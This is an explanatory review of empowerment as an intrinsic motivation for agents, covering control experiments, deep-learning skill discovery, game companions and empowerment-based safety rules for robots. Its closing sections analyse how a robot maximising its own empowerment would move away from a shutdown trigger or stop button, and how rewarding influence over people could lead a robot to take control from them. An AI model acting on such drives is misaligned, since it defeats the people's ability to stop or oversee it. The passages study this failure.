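Real positions, speeds and angles vary continuously, which causes a problem even with unlimited computing power. If an action can take any value and the world has no noise, the action can carry an infinite amount of information. A limited set of actions causes a related problem. In an exact simulation, nearly every sequence of actions ends in a slightly different state, so every starting point gets the same maximum score. Jung and colleagues therefore added random noise to their simulations, so that almost identical outcomes overlapped and no longer counted as separate.

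In one early task, a motor had to swing a hanging pendulum upright but was too weak to lift it in a single movement. A greedy controller with five levels of force and a three-step horizon swung the pendulum back and forth to build up energy, brought it upright and kept it there. It behaved almost like an optimal controller given the upright position as its goal.

Another task was to ride a simulated bicycle that counted as fallen once it leaned more than 12 degrees. After a fall, no action had any effect, so empowerment was zero. The controller kept the bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions, and many of its failures began from positions where no controller could have succeeded.

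The hardest task was the acrobot, a two-part pendulum that resembles a gymnast on a high bar and has a motor only at the hips. The controller swung it up into a handstand and held it there. This result depended more on human design than the other two did. The motor's two original actions, full force in either direction, can't hold a handstand, so Jung and colleagues added a third, a ready-made balancing routine that works only near the handstand position. The controller used empowerment to reach that position and choose the routine, which then supplied the fine control.

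Jung and colleagues also reported that they informally looked for the shortest horizon that gave the desired effect in each experiment. They had no better method than trial and error for matching the horizon, the noise and the time-step length. Although the formula contained no goal, the researchers tuned its settings with a desired behaviour in mind.

In a further experiment, the agent had to learn how the pendulum worked as it went along. It took three episodes of 500 steps to behave well consistently. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm that was given an explicit goal, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the possible states, but ended up performing somewhat better on that goal.

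The difference in speed had other causes besides empowerment. The empowerment agent learned with a statistical model that generalises from one state to similar ones, while RMAX learned about each grid square separately and also had to discover where the goal was. Jung and colleagues also gave the empowerment agent a bonus for actions whose results it could not yet predict, so its exploration did not come purely from empowerment.

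All this was too slow to run on a robot in real time. In 2012 Salge, Glackin and Polani introduced a faster approximation, which Salge and colleagues explain in their survey. It treats the effect of small actions as linear, with bell-shaped noise, and splits the channel into independent parts. Empowerment is then

C = max Σᵢ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢPᵢ),

where gᵢ is the strength of the ith part relative to the noise and Pᵢ is the power that the agent puts into it. The total power cannot exceed a limit P. The best strategy is to put power into the strongest part first and to start using the next one when returns diminish.

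The choice of P could reverse the result. With a weak motor, the pendulum had the most empowerment when upright. With a stronger motor and certain time steps, a new peak in empowerment appeared around the lowest position, and the pendulum stayed there. Only the strongest part of the channel matters at low power, but the other parts also count at higher power, which can change which state has the most empowerment. Salge and colleagues observed that an agent with a strong motor can reach everything it needs from the bottom without delicate balancing. The upright position therefore has the most empowerment only for certain motors, horizons and levels of noise.

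### Other agents and changeable worlds

Philippe Capdepuy, also at Hertfordshire, extended empowerment in two ways, one of which was a closed-loop version that allows for feedback. Capdepuy pointed out that this version is easier to calculate using directed information, a form of mutual information that accounts for the order of events, and gave an example in which feedback increased empowerment.

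Other experiments put several agents in the same world to study how they affected one another, which the single-agent experiments of 2005 could not show. According to Salge and colleagues, when each agent pursued its own empowerment, the results depended heavily on the scenario. In some cases, one agent could gain only at another's expense. In others, all the agents ended up with high empowerment although none was trying to help the others. Some cases settled into equilibria like those in game theory.

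In one of these studies, agents could sense only how crowded each direction was. An agent alone in empty space had nothing to sense, and one in the middle of a crowd could not move. Simulated evolution produced groups that arranged themselves into structures between these extremes.

Salge, Glackin and Polani published another extension in 2014, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. Agents in the earlier maze could only look for a good place, but these agents could make one by rearranging a three-dimensional world of blocks inspired by the video game Minecraft. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers sampled a small number of action sequences instead of examining all of them. Agents that pursued empowerment changed their surroundings, and agents with different abilities left different structures behind.

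### A parallel idea from physics

In 2013 the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed a similar principle in *Causal Entropic Forces*. They imagined a force that pushes a system towards states with a greater variety of possible futures:

F = T ∇S(X, τ).

S is the entropy of the paths the system could take from state X over the next τ seconds, ∇ gives the direction in which S rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. In their simulations, too, a cart balanced a pole without being given that goal.

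Empowerment counts only the variety that an agent's actions cause, because it subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. The entropic force does not subtract this uncertainty, so it also counts variety that the agent does not cause. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a television showing random noise. An agent that seeks varied futures for their own sake would have a reason to sit in front of it, but an agent that seeks empowerment would not, unless it could control the pixels.

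Salge and colleagues thought the entropic principle might be a "proto-empowerment" that could emerge from physics before there were any agents. They added that this depended on systems tending to produce entropy as fast as they can, a more basic principle that nobody had managed to derive from the laws of physics.

Tiomkin and colleagues, including Polani and the information theorist Naftali Tishby, later connected the two ideas mathematically. Assuming small actions and small amounts of noise, they defined a general form of empowerment in which one can choose how long the agent acts, waits and then observes. Ordinary empowerment is the case where the agent acts throughout and observes only the final state. If the agent acts only at the start and observes the whole path that follows, the result is a version of the entropic force that counts only the variety the agent causes. A third case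 is related to the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast two nearly identical starting points drift apart, but it counts only drift in directions the agent can control.

This helps explain why the pendulum experiments worked. Gravity pulls a hanging pendulum back after a small push, but pulls an upright one further away. A brief push moves a one-metre pendulum about 2.3 times as far in half a second if it starts upright rather than hanging. A weak agent therefore has most influence at the point of unstable balance. In the simulations of Tiomkin and colleagues, a motor with about a tenth of the force needed to hold the pendulum horizontal got it upright in 10 to 13 seconds, depending on the version of the measure.

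The explanation also suggests that balancing tasks are unusually favourable to empowerment. Engineers use them as benchmarks because the target is unstable, and that instability gives a weak agent influence. Jung and colleagues had already remarked that all their tasks were about survival, meaning the agent had to avoid states where it could no longer do anything. Tiomkin and colleagues wrote that greedy empowerment was unlikely to be enough for something as complex as a humanoid robot, and proposed combining it with specific goals and learning.

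### Evidence about evolution and people

The simulations show that a measure that doesn't specify a task can produce sensible behaviour, at least in some small worlds. This makes it more plausible that animals could benefit from something similar, but it does not show that they evolved it. In the sensor experiments, the researchers chose empowerment as the fitness function, so the results indicate what evolution would produce if it selected for empowerment. Salge and colleagues later suggested evolving agents for some other purpose and then measuring their empowerment, which would be a better test. Even then, a rise in empowerment might only mean that capable agents score well on many measures of capability.

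The group claimed that organisms behave as if they maximise empowerment, not that they calculate it. This weaker claim is easier to believe but harder to refute, because almost any successful animal keeps some options open.

Studies of people can test the claim about behaviour more directly. In their 2017 paper on the laws of robotics, Salge and Polani cited initial experiments by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith (2013), in which people became frustrated with control tasks that gave them little empowerment. This fits the idea that people value control, but tasks with low empowerment are also hard to do well, and failure is itself frustrating.

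Brändle and colleagues' 2023 study analysed 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players start with four elements and combine them to create up to 720 objects. Players' choices suggested that they wanted not just immediate success but objects that would let them create still more. This preference disappeared in a version of the game without recognisable objects, which suggests that players relied on their knowledge of the world to guess what would be useful.

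This is the strongest evidence from people for something like empowerment, but the study used a different quantity from the one Klyubin and colleagues defined. It was concerned with how many further objects an object could help create, whereas the 2005 measure is the capacity of a channel from actions to sensor readings. The aim of the game is also to discover as many objects as possible, which gives players another reason to favour versatile ones. A player who simply planned ahead would make many of the same choices without valuing options for their own sake.

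## What changed when deep reinforcement learning took it up?

Ten years after the first papers, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm was still practical only in small worlds. Meanwhile, deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, had produced programs that learned to play video games from the pixels on the screen. At Google DeepMind, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) combined empowerment with deep reinforcement learning in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. In the acknowledgements, they thank Polani of the Hertfordshire group for his guidance.

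### A bound that a network can raise

Mutual information is symmetric, so it can be written in terms of uncertainty about the actions instead of uncertainty about the outcome:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s).

Here s is the starting state, A is the sequence of actions, and S′ is the final state. The first term measures how varied the actions are. The second measures how much uncertainty about the actions remains when only the starting and final states are known.

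Calculating the second term requires p(a | s′, s), the true probability of each action sequence given its start and end, which the agent doesn't know. Mohamed and Rezende replaced it with a decoder q(a | s′, s), a neural network that guesses the actions. Since log p equals log q + log(p/q), the formula becomes

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) + E[log q(A | S′, s)] + E[log(p/q)],

where E stands for an average over the agent's experience. The last term is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's guesses. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the guesses are exactly right. Leaving it out can therefore only lower the total:

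I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log q(A | S′, s)].

The right-hand side is a variational bound, a computable lower limit on mutual information that a neural network can be trained to raise. David Barber and Felix Agakov had derived it about a decade earlier.

The two lamp buttons that misfire one time in ten give 0.53 bits when the agent presses them equally often. If the lamp is on, a decoder that assigns the "on" button a 90 per cent probability is exactly right, so the bound is also 0.53 bits. A decoder that assigns 99 per cent gives a bound of only 0.32 bits, and one that always assigns 50 per cent gives zero. The buttons are the same in all three cases, so a low bound can mean either that the agent has little control or that the decoder has learned little.

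Training the decoder is ordinary supervised learning. The agent acts, records the starting state, its actions and the final state, and adjusts the network to give those actions a higher probability given the two states. The agent doesn't need a model of the world, because acting in the world already produces outcomes with the right frequencies. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, explains why guessing actions is usually easier than predicting outcomes. On a grid, only one move leads from a given cell to a particular neighbour, but any of four cells may come next. A simple network trained to predict the next cell tends to predict an average of the four.

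Empowerment also requires the best distribution over actions, so Mohamed and Rezende alternated between improving the decoder and improving that distribution. They had to limit the entropy of the actions because the second step could otherwise diverge. They also trained another network to estimate empowerment for any state in a single pass. This estimate is a fitted approximation, so it can exceed the true value even though the formula behind it is a lower bound. But the computation grows in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially.

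### What the agents did from pixels

Mohamed and Rezende first tested the method in worlds of at most 400 states, where they could still calculate empowerment exactly. The network saw only images of 20 by 20 pixels, and the horizon was five steps. Its maps of empowerment peaked in the same places as the exact ones: the middle of a room, the centre of a cross-shaped room, and the area near the doors between two rooms. In the two-room world, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values but an R² of 0.90. This suggests that the estimates ranked the cells correctly but were somewhat wrong in size, which is good enough for an agent that only has to pick the best neighbouring state.

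The next experiments used worlds with too many states for the exact method. In one, a locked door separated two rooms. Empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, then near the door. In another, lava flowed through a maze, and the agent walled itself off with bricks. In a three-dimensional physics simulation, an agent learned to escape a predator that sent it to a random place whenever it was caught. These agents received no reward for surviving. With no exact values for comparison, the evidence for the method is that the agents' behaviour looks sensible.

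Up to this point, only the method of calculation had changed. Each state still had a value, and the agent moved towards states with higher values. But Mohamed and Rezende also noticed that the distribution over actions, until then used to score states, would make a good exploration policy because it reaches all the states within the horizon equally often. Later work made learning this policy the main goal.

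### From action sequences to options

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, replaced action sequences with options. An option is a policy with a rule for when to stop, such as walking to a door and correcting course on the way. The mutual information now runs from the option Ω to the state S_f in which it ends:

I(Ω; S_f | s₀) = H(Ω | s₀) − H(Ω | S_f, s₀).

The same bound applies, with a decoder that guesses which option the agent was following. When an option ends, the agent receives the reward

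r = log q(Ω | s₀, S_f) − log p(Ω | s₀).

With 30 equally likely options, the reward is 4.91 bits if the decoder correctly identifies the option with certainty, and zero if it does no better than chance. An option earns a high reward only if it ends somewhere the others rarely go.

Options are closed-loop, because the agent can react to what happens along the way. Gregor and colleagues showed why this matters with a "dangerous" grid coloured like a chessboard. The agent can safely move only left or right from one colour and only up or down from the other. A wrong move sends it to a trap, and sometimes a correct move fails at random. If the agent commits to a sequence in advance, it soon loses track of which colour it is on. Its open-loop empowerment is low and falls as the horizon grows, so it prefers to stay in a corridor at the edge. A closed-loop agent can cross the board safely by checking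 the colour of its square before each move.

The difference was also large in a more ordinary world, a noisy 25-by-25 grid with four rooms. In 25 steps, an open-loop agent could reliably reach the equivalent of 4.7 different end states, and a closed-loop agent could reach 45.9. The two versions differ a great deal when the world is noisy and the horizon is long, although Salge and colleagues had expected them to be close in most scenarios.

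Gregor and colleagues also counted only the options an agent could learn to carry out, arguing that the others are of no use to it. Unlike the "empty shell" calculation of 2008, the new estimate depends on what the controller has learned, so it rises with practice even when the body and the world stay the same. In a world with three movable blocks, the agent first learned to reach different places and then to push the blocks, and its estimate rose to the equivalent of about 1,200 end states.

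The first version of the algorithm worked with simple function approximation and a small set of options, but failed with neural networks until the researchers alternated between training the policy and the reward, holding one fixed while the other learned. It also explored poorly. When the agent reached a new place, the decoder had not yet learned which option led there, so the reward was low and the agent learned to avoid it. A second version dropped the explicit options and trained the decoder to recover individual actions from the final observation. This version scaled to images from a three-dimensional world.

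### From options to skills

*Variational Intrinsic Control* still produced an estimate of each state's empowerment, and it listed the search for high-empowerment states as one of two uses for the method. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, kept only the behaviours. In their method, usually called DIAYN, the agent draws a label z at random at the start of each episode and acts according to that label throughout. The behaviour under each label is a skill. Training maximises

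I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z).

The first term on the right favours a varied set of labels, and the second favours states that reveal which skill is running. The third makes each skill act as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable, which pushes the skills apart. The reward for recognisability is log q(z | s) − log p(z), the same as in the earlier method except that the agent receives it at every step.

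Eysenbach and colleagues also fixed p(z), so that every skill kept the same probability throughout training. They had found that *Variational Intrinsic Control*, which learns these probabilities, picks the more diverse skills more often. Only those skills are then trained, and soon just a handful remain.

The formulas show how far the aim had moved:

- Empowerment: max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)
- *Variational Intrinsic Control*: max over p(Ω | s₀) and the policy of I(Ω; S_f | s₀)
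- DIAYN: max over the policy of I(Z; S) + H(A | S, Z), with p(z) fixed

The original definition takes the channel as given by the world and maximises over the inputs. In DIAYN, the designer fixes the inputs, which are skill labels, and training changes the channel, because the policy decides where each label leads. The goal has therefore changed from going where the agent has many options to learning a set number of behaviours that an observer can tell apart.

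The result no longer measures how much control the agent could have over its environment. With 50 equally likely labels, I(Z; S) cannot exceed log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits, whether the agent can reach 50 distinguishable places or 50,000. The formula also no longer includes the starting state, so it can't be used to compare the value of different states.

DIAYN's reward gives each state a number, but it can rank states in the opposite order from empowerment. In the walled three-by-three room, the middle has the highest two-step empowerment and the corners the lowest. Suppose an agent starts in the middle and learns four skills, one for each corner. A corner identifies the skill completely, so the reward there is the full 2 bits. All four skills pass through the middle equally often, so the reward there is zero.

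DIAYN succeeded as a way of learning behaviours. Without any task reward, a simulated two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards and do flips, and a four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along curves. Some skills happened to solve standard benchmark tasks. A second controller that chose among the skills got the cheetah over hurdles and the ant round a series of waypoints. It beat several established methods at both tasks.

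Eysenbach and colleagues wrote that their objective could be read as the empowerment of an agent whose actions are skills. Later accounts mostly classify the method by the skills it produces. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, teaches it under skill discovery, and the survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* puts both it and *Variational Intrinsic Control* under skill learning. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) is more critical, arguing that a fixed distribution of skills, which ignores the agent's state, "completely changes the original motivation" for using options.

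### Real-time control

Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017) did not follow this turn. In *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, they wrote that their main goal was to estimate the value of states, not to obtain a particular policy. They worked at Volkswagen and wanted an alternative to hand-written cost functions for robots. They used the same bound but kept the distribution that measures empowerment separate from the policy that acts. The policy learned to collect as much empowerment as possible over time.

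Unlike Mohamed and Rezende's method, "Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment" used a model of how the world responds to actions, and learned it from sensor data when none was available. Because the model was differentiable, the program could work out how a small change in an action would affect later empowerment and adjust the policy accordingly. After training, the agent no longer had to calculate empowerment. It only ran a small network, which took a fixed amount of time and removed the delay that had kept earlier methods from controlling a robot in real time.

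In simulation, the policy swung up a pendulum and steered a ball to the middle of a box. When four balls shared the box, each sensing its surroundings through 40 laser distance readings, they avoided the walls and one another but stayed fairly close together. A ball's movements change its readings more when another ball is nearby, so staying close raises empowerment as long as the balls don't collide. A two-legged robot learned to balance, because its leg movements have little effect once it has fallen. Balance is only a prerequisite for walking, and the benchmark rewards moving forward quickly. Karl and colleagues left tests on physical robots to future work.

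### What the bound can miss

A loose bound is a serious problem when an agent uses it to compare places. According to Belikov, the reward can fall short of true empowerment because the decoder is wrong or because the agent's way of acting doesn't use the channel's full capacity. If the decoder is better in familiar places, the agent will overrate them, as happened in *Variational Intrinsic Control*. Karl and colleagues reply that training the decoder closes the gap caused by decoder error, and that a sufficiently flexible network makes the bound tight. That answers the objection only once the decoder has finished learning, because the reward keeps changing with the decoder during training.

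*Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) showed that the version of variational intrinsic control without explicit options has a biased reward in environments with randomness, so it can settle on less than the maximum empowerment even with more training.

Learned world models have a different weakness in that they can be inaccurate. Mohamed and Rezende avoided them because accurate ones were hard to learn, and the model-based versions they tried were less efficient. An agent that seeks empowerment inside a faulty model may also head for states where the model overestimates the agent's control. Karl and colleagues used incoming observations to keep the model's estimate of the current state from drifting away from the real one. This doesn't correct mistakes about actions the agent has never tried, but an agent without a model has no information about those actions either.

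The most persistent complaint about skill learning is that the reward favours states that are easy to decode. Eysenbach and colleagues had recognised that a slight, uninteresting difference can be enough to tell two skills apart. They added the random-action term to address this, and proved that on simple grids the best skills divide the space evenly or nearly evenly. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) nevertheless found that in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, DIAYN often stayed in corners and other easily recognised areas. It covered even less of the grid when its input was colour images.

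*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives a mathematical counterexample. An agent doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. It can go to a state that reveals which world it is in, or to one of two "label" states that reveal only which skill is running. Sending each skill to its own label state maximizes DIAYN's objective, and none of the objective's best solutions explores as well as going to the state that reveals the world. The random-action term doesn't help, because the agent can act just as randomly in a label state.

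Several proposed fixes use more than mutual information. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) describes a family of methods, including METRA, that represent states as points on a learned map and reward each skill for moving in its own direction. The distance between two points on the map can't exceed a chosen measure of the distance between the states, so a skill can't earn a large reward for a trivial difference. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) uses competitive games to guide learning and uses mutual information only to sort the resulting behaviours into skills. Eysenbach and colleagues had already proposed the simpler fix of showing the decoder only the features that matter, such as the position of the ant's body. All three reintroduce some of the designer's judgement, which the 2005 proposal was meant to avoid.

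Another objection concerns planning. Reinforcement learning usually breaks a long problem into steps, so that the value of a state is the next reward plus the value of the state that follows. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) points out that entropy adds up along a path in this way but mutual information does not. It argues for maximising the entropy of future actions and states directly instead. Karl and colleagues had worked around the problem by treating each state's one-step empowerment as an ordinary reward and adding up those rewards. In their pendulum and single-ball experiments, this produced much the same behaviour as multi-step empowerment, though the two quantities differ.

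### Estimators and theory since 2025

Some recent work has returned to valuing states. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, trained an agent to seek empowerment before giving it a task, so that it would learn the task faster. Skill discovery also prepares agents for later tasks, but they wanted one adaptable policy instead of a collection of skills. To avoid choosing a horizon, they added up empowerment over many horizons and gave longer ones less weight:

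E_λ(s) = Σₖ λᵏ Eₖ₊₁(s), for k from 0 to H.

In the three-by-three room, four-step empowerment is the same in every cell, but the weighted sum still differs between cells. With λ = 0.5 and horizons of one to four steps, it is 5.10 in the middle and 4.02 in a corner. Schneider and colleagues reported that agents pretrained with long horizons needed less data to adapt to new tasks. They tested this in grid worlds where they could calculate empowerment exactly, and left larger problems to future research.

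Other researchers have gone back to estimators that need no decoder. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) both build on the approximation the Hertfordshire group used in 2012, which treats the effects of actions as linear and the noise as Gaussian. The control paper extends it so that the actions an agent is planning can affect its empowerment. The multi-agent paper adds an explicit sensor that selects which parts of the future an agent tries to control, much as in the 2005 definition.

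*C-STEP* (2026) deals with the infinite capacity of continuous worlds without noise. It adds a little noise of size ε, which gives

C = max h(S′ | s) − ln(ε√(2πe)),

where h is the continuous version of entropy. The second term is the same in every state, so *C-STEP* drops it and ranks states by the first. The argument works when the noise is very small. With more noise the ranking can change, as the pendulum experiments had shown.

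*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of what an agent gives up by being in control. It defines plasticity as how much an agent's observations influence its actions, and measures it with a generalised form of directed information, the quantity Capdepuy had used for closed-loop empowerment. An agent and its environment each receive signals and send signals back, so the same measure applies in both directions, and an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker and each is the other's environment, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment.

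Abel and colleagues then proved that an agent's empowerment and plasticity, measured over the same period, cannot add up to more than a limit set by the length of the period and the number of possible actions and observations. Their example is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the first room, the light changes at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse can learn from the light but not control it. In the last room, the lever fully controls the light, so the mouse learns nothing new from it. In the rooms between, more control over the light means less to learn from it.

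This theorem is about the information a particular agent actually sends and receives, which Ji and colleagues call effective empowerment. It does not directly limit potential empowerment, the quantity introduced in 2005. Abel and colleagues left efficient estimators to future work, so researchers cannot yet easily measure the trade-off in trained agents.

Researchers have meanwhile brought skill discovery back to biology. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) compared several intrinsic drives as explanations of fruit fly behaviour and found that DIAYN best explained its behavioural and neural data together. This supports a drive towards distinguishable behaviours, which is quite different from the original hypothesis that animals seek states with many options.

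### Control as a means of exploration

The deep-learning papers treated control mainly as a way to explore, to learn later tasks faster or to avoid writing a reward function. Gregor and colleagues showed that an agent collected a reward sooner if it had first practised without one. Eysenbach and colleagues recommended the skills their agents learned as pretraining. Neither paper discusses what an agent with a great deal of control might do to anyone else, nor do those by Mohamed and Rezende or by Karl and colleagues. The dangers in these papers are to the agent, such as lava, a predator or a trap. Eysenbach and colleagues did cite research on how hard it is to write a reward function that produces the intended behaviour, a central concern in AI safety, but they used it to argue for learning without rewards.

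Recent work includes more exceptions. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains skills that each control a chosen part of the world with as few side effects as possible, and finds that a penalty based on mutual information does not reliably achieve this. *C-STEP* uses empowerment to make training mobile agents safer. Abel and colleagues mention safety and alignment among the uses of empowerment and suggest that its balance with plasticity may matter for designing safe agents, but they do not develop the idea.

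## When did robots begin to protect other people's empowerment?

The agents described so far raised their own empowerment. At a workshop in Freiburg in 2014, Salge, Glackin and Polani suggested that a robot could also act to preserve a person's empowerment. Simulations followed in 2016, but they used a computer game character rather than a robot.

### A companion in a dungeon

Many games give the player a computer-controlled companion, a non-player character (NPC) meant to help. Programmers usually script its behaviour, so it often fails in situations they did not foresee. *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) proposed a companion that needed neither a script nor a description of the player's goals. The companion was meant to keep the player able to play, support the player without getting in the way,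 and stay alive so that it could keep helping.

They called their rule coupled empowerment maximisation. At each turn, the companion picks the action with the highest expected value of

0.5 E(player) + 0.3 E(transfer) + 0.2 E(companion).

The first and last terms are the two characters' own empowerment. Transfer empowerment is the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to another agent's sensors, here from the companion's actions to the player's sensors. It rewards the companion for being where it can affect the player, which the researchers called "operational proximity". A companion that can only open doors from a control panel, for example, helps most by staying at the panel, even if the player is far away. The researchers found the weights by experiment and used a horizon of two moves.

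In the test game, the characters took turns moving one cell, shooting or doing nothing. When an enemy was about to shoot the player, the companion killed the enemy as long as the weight on the player's empowerment was above zero, whatever the other two weights were. A dead player has no empowerment, so the companion needed no separate rule about saving lives.

At first, the companion did not react to injuries. In most games, a wounded character can do everything a healthy one can until its health runs out, so a wound does not reduce empowerment unless the character could die within the horizon. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore changed the model so that a character's actions succeed only with probability h/h_max, where h is its current health and h_max its maximum. Every injury then lowered empowerment immediately.

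The companion sometimes kept away from the player because it treated all the player's possible actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion. The researchers also corrected this, adding a "trust" rule that made the companion ignore player actions likely to reduce its own empowerment to zero.

Transfer empowerment mattered most in a corridor. Because a corridor leaves few places to go, a companion that maximized only its own empowerment stayed in the middle of the room when the player left. With a transfer weight of at least 0.3, it followed the player. It also tended to stand diagonally from the player, close but not blocking the player's next step.

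In the hardest scenario, one enemy threatened the companion while another threatened the player. If the player could survive a hit, the companion escaped first, letting the player be hurt, and then killed the player's attacker. If the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself instead. These choices are sensible, but the evidence is the researchers' own description of a few scenes. They left it to later work to test whether people enjoy playing with such a companion.

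### The same rule with a minus sign

In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) turned the companion into an opponent by making the weight on the player's empowerment negative. The default weights were 0.5 for the opponent's own empowerment, −0.5 for the player's and 0.1 for transfer empowerment, and the horizon was three moves. In an arena surrounded by lava, an opponent that could push other characters pushed the player into the lava and blocked the way back.

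The researchers then let the opponent heal the player. It still pushed the player into the lava, but healed the player when death was near. This kept the player alive, but with too little health to reach safety. The paper compares this to the behaviour of a "super-villain". The opponent could control a living player, and that control added to its own empowerment. When the researchers gave the opponent's own empowerment less weight, it let the player die.

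The companion and the opponent therefore calculate empowerment in the same way and differ only in a sign and some weights. An earlier 2016 paper by Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues, *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, had already covered both cases. It used the example of a painting class. A teacher who temporarily restricts students to certain techniques may help them master those techniques, but a permanent restriction can do harm. With a horizon shorter than the lesson, both restrictions would lower the students' empowerment by the same amount.

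### Asimov's laws without words

Salge and Polani applied the idea to robots in 2017, using the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as their model. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Asimov said the laws describe what people want from any tool: it should be safe, do as it is told and not break.

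Salge and Polani agreed with the aims of Asimov's laws but doubted that anyone could implement them as sentences. A robot senses the world so differently from a person that a word such as "harm" has no obvious counterpart in its data. Even a robot that understood language as well as a person would face ambiguity, since lawyers argue in court about what counts as harm. In Asimov's stories, robots find loopholes in the laws. The Second Law is the most demanding, because it requires a robot to understand any order a person might give.

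They also thought a kill switch was too crude to be the main safety measure. Stopping a robot can hurt someone if the robot is doing something vital, and sometimes a robot has to act to prevent damage. They wanted guidelines that would take the situation into account, and proposed three measures of empowerment.

| Measure | Channel | Law | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The person's actions to the person's sensors | First | Protect the person and keep out of the way |
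| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's actions to the robot's sensors | Second | Stay where the person can influence it and respond reliably |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's actions to the robot's sensors | Third | Avoid damage and breakdown |

In each case, the robot acts to raise the measure. Salge and Polani thus treated a robot's own empowerment as useful for self-preservation, a year after Amodei and colleagues considered penalising it.

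Simulations of a person and a robot in a room showed how each measure changed with the robot's position. In the human empowerment example, a laser beam blocked the person's path but did not harm the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam and cleared the way, but only if the person was close enough to the beam to walk through. If the robot stood right beside the person, it got in the way and lowered the person's empowerment.

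Robot empowerment was calculated with a safety mechanism that switched the robot off whenever it came too close to the person. The robot's empowerment was zero within that distance and reduced just outside it, because the person might step forward. A robot that could predict which way the person would walk lost less empowerment by standing on the opposite side. Under this measure alone, the robot had no reason to stay near the person, and the shutdown gave it a reason to keep away.

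Transfer empowerment had the opposite effect. It was higher in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance, because the person could decide there whether the robot could move. In another simulation, the robot copied the person's movements whenever it could see them, and transfer empowerment was high wherever the robot had a clear view of the person. Salge and Polani suggested that a person could learn how the robot responded and use movements as simple commands.

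They acknowledged that this was far from obeying spoken orders. The measure rewards any consistent response, whether or not it is correct. A robot that always goes left when the person signals right scores as well as one that always goes right, just as a lamp button that always does the opposite of what it should still gives 1 bit.

In the dungeon game, transfer empowerment ran from the companion to the player. For robots, Salge and Polani had it run from the person to the robot, for two reasons. First, a robot can make its own responses more reliable, but people should not have to change theirs to suit a robot. Second, if two agents share their surroundings, neither can control what the other fully controls. Rewarding a robot for its influence over a person would therefore give it a reason to take control away from that person.

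"Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics" (2017) did not test its three measures on a physical robot. The nearest case it cites is a 2013 experiment in which a robot followed a person while avoiding tight passages that would have reduced its own empowerment. The experimenters had explicitly programmed the robot to follow the person.

Applying human empowerment to a real robot would also require a model of what the person can do and sense. The choice of sensors determines which abilities the robot protects, so a model that includes only the person's position would protect only movement. The robot's behavior would also depend on its horizon, which is how far ahead it calculates empowerment. A short horizon is enough for the robot to stop a bullet, but an environmental law that limits what people may do now to prevent damage later would count only as a loss of empowerment.

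Salge and Polani wrote that they did not claim to give "a complete and sufficient account for ethical robot behavior". At this stage, they regarded safety, compliance and robustness as secondary to the robot's job.

### When the measures conflict

A simplified version of the shutdown example makes the conflict it already contains easier to see. Suppose a person has a stop button that works only at short range, and the robot expects the person to press it half of the time. The robot has the same five moves and position sensor as the agent on the open grid. Its one-step empowerment is again 2.32 bits out of range, but drops to 1 bit in range, where half of its steps fail.

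Transfer empowerment is zero when the robot is out of the stop button's range. In range, it is 1 bit while the robot is walking, because the person decides whether the next step happens. If the person's own empowerment is the same in both cases, and transfer and robot empowerment have equal weight, transfer and robot empowerment add up to 2 bits in range and 2.32 bits out of range, so the robot moves away from the stop button.

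The dungeon game used weights of 0.3 for transfer and 0.2 for the robot's own empowerment. With those weights, the totals are 0.50 in range and 0.46 out of range, so the robot stays. If the robot can also step diagonally, its own empowerment becomes 1.5 bits in range and 3.17 out of range. The totals are then 0.60 and 0.63, so the robot leaves again, although the weights have not changed. Weights that keep one robot within reach of its stop button may not keep a slightly more agile robot there.

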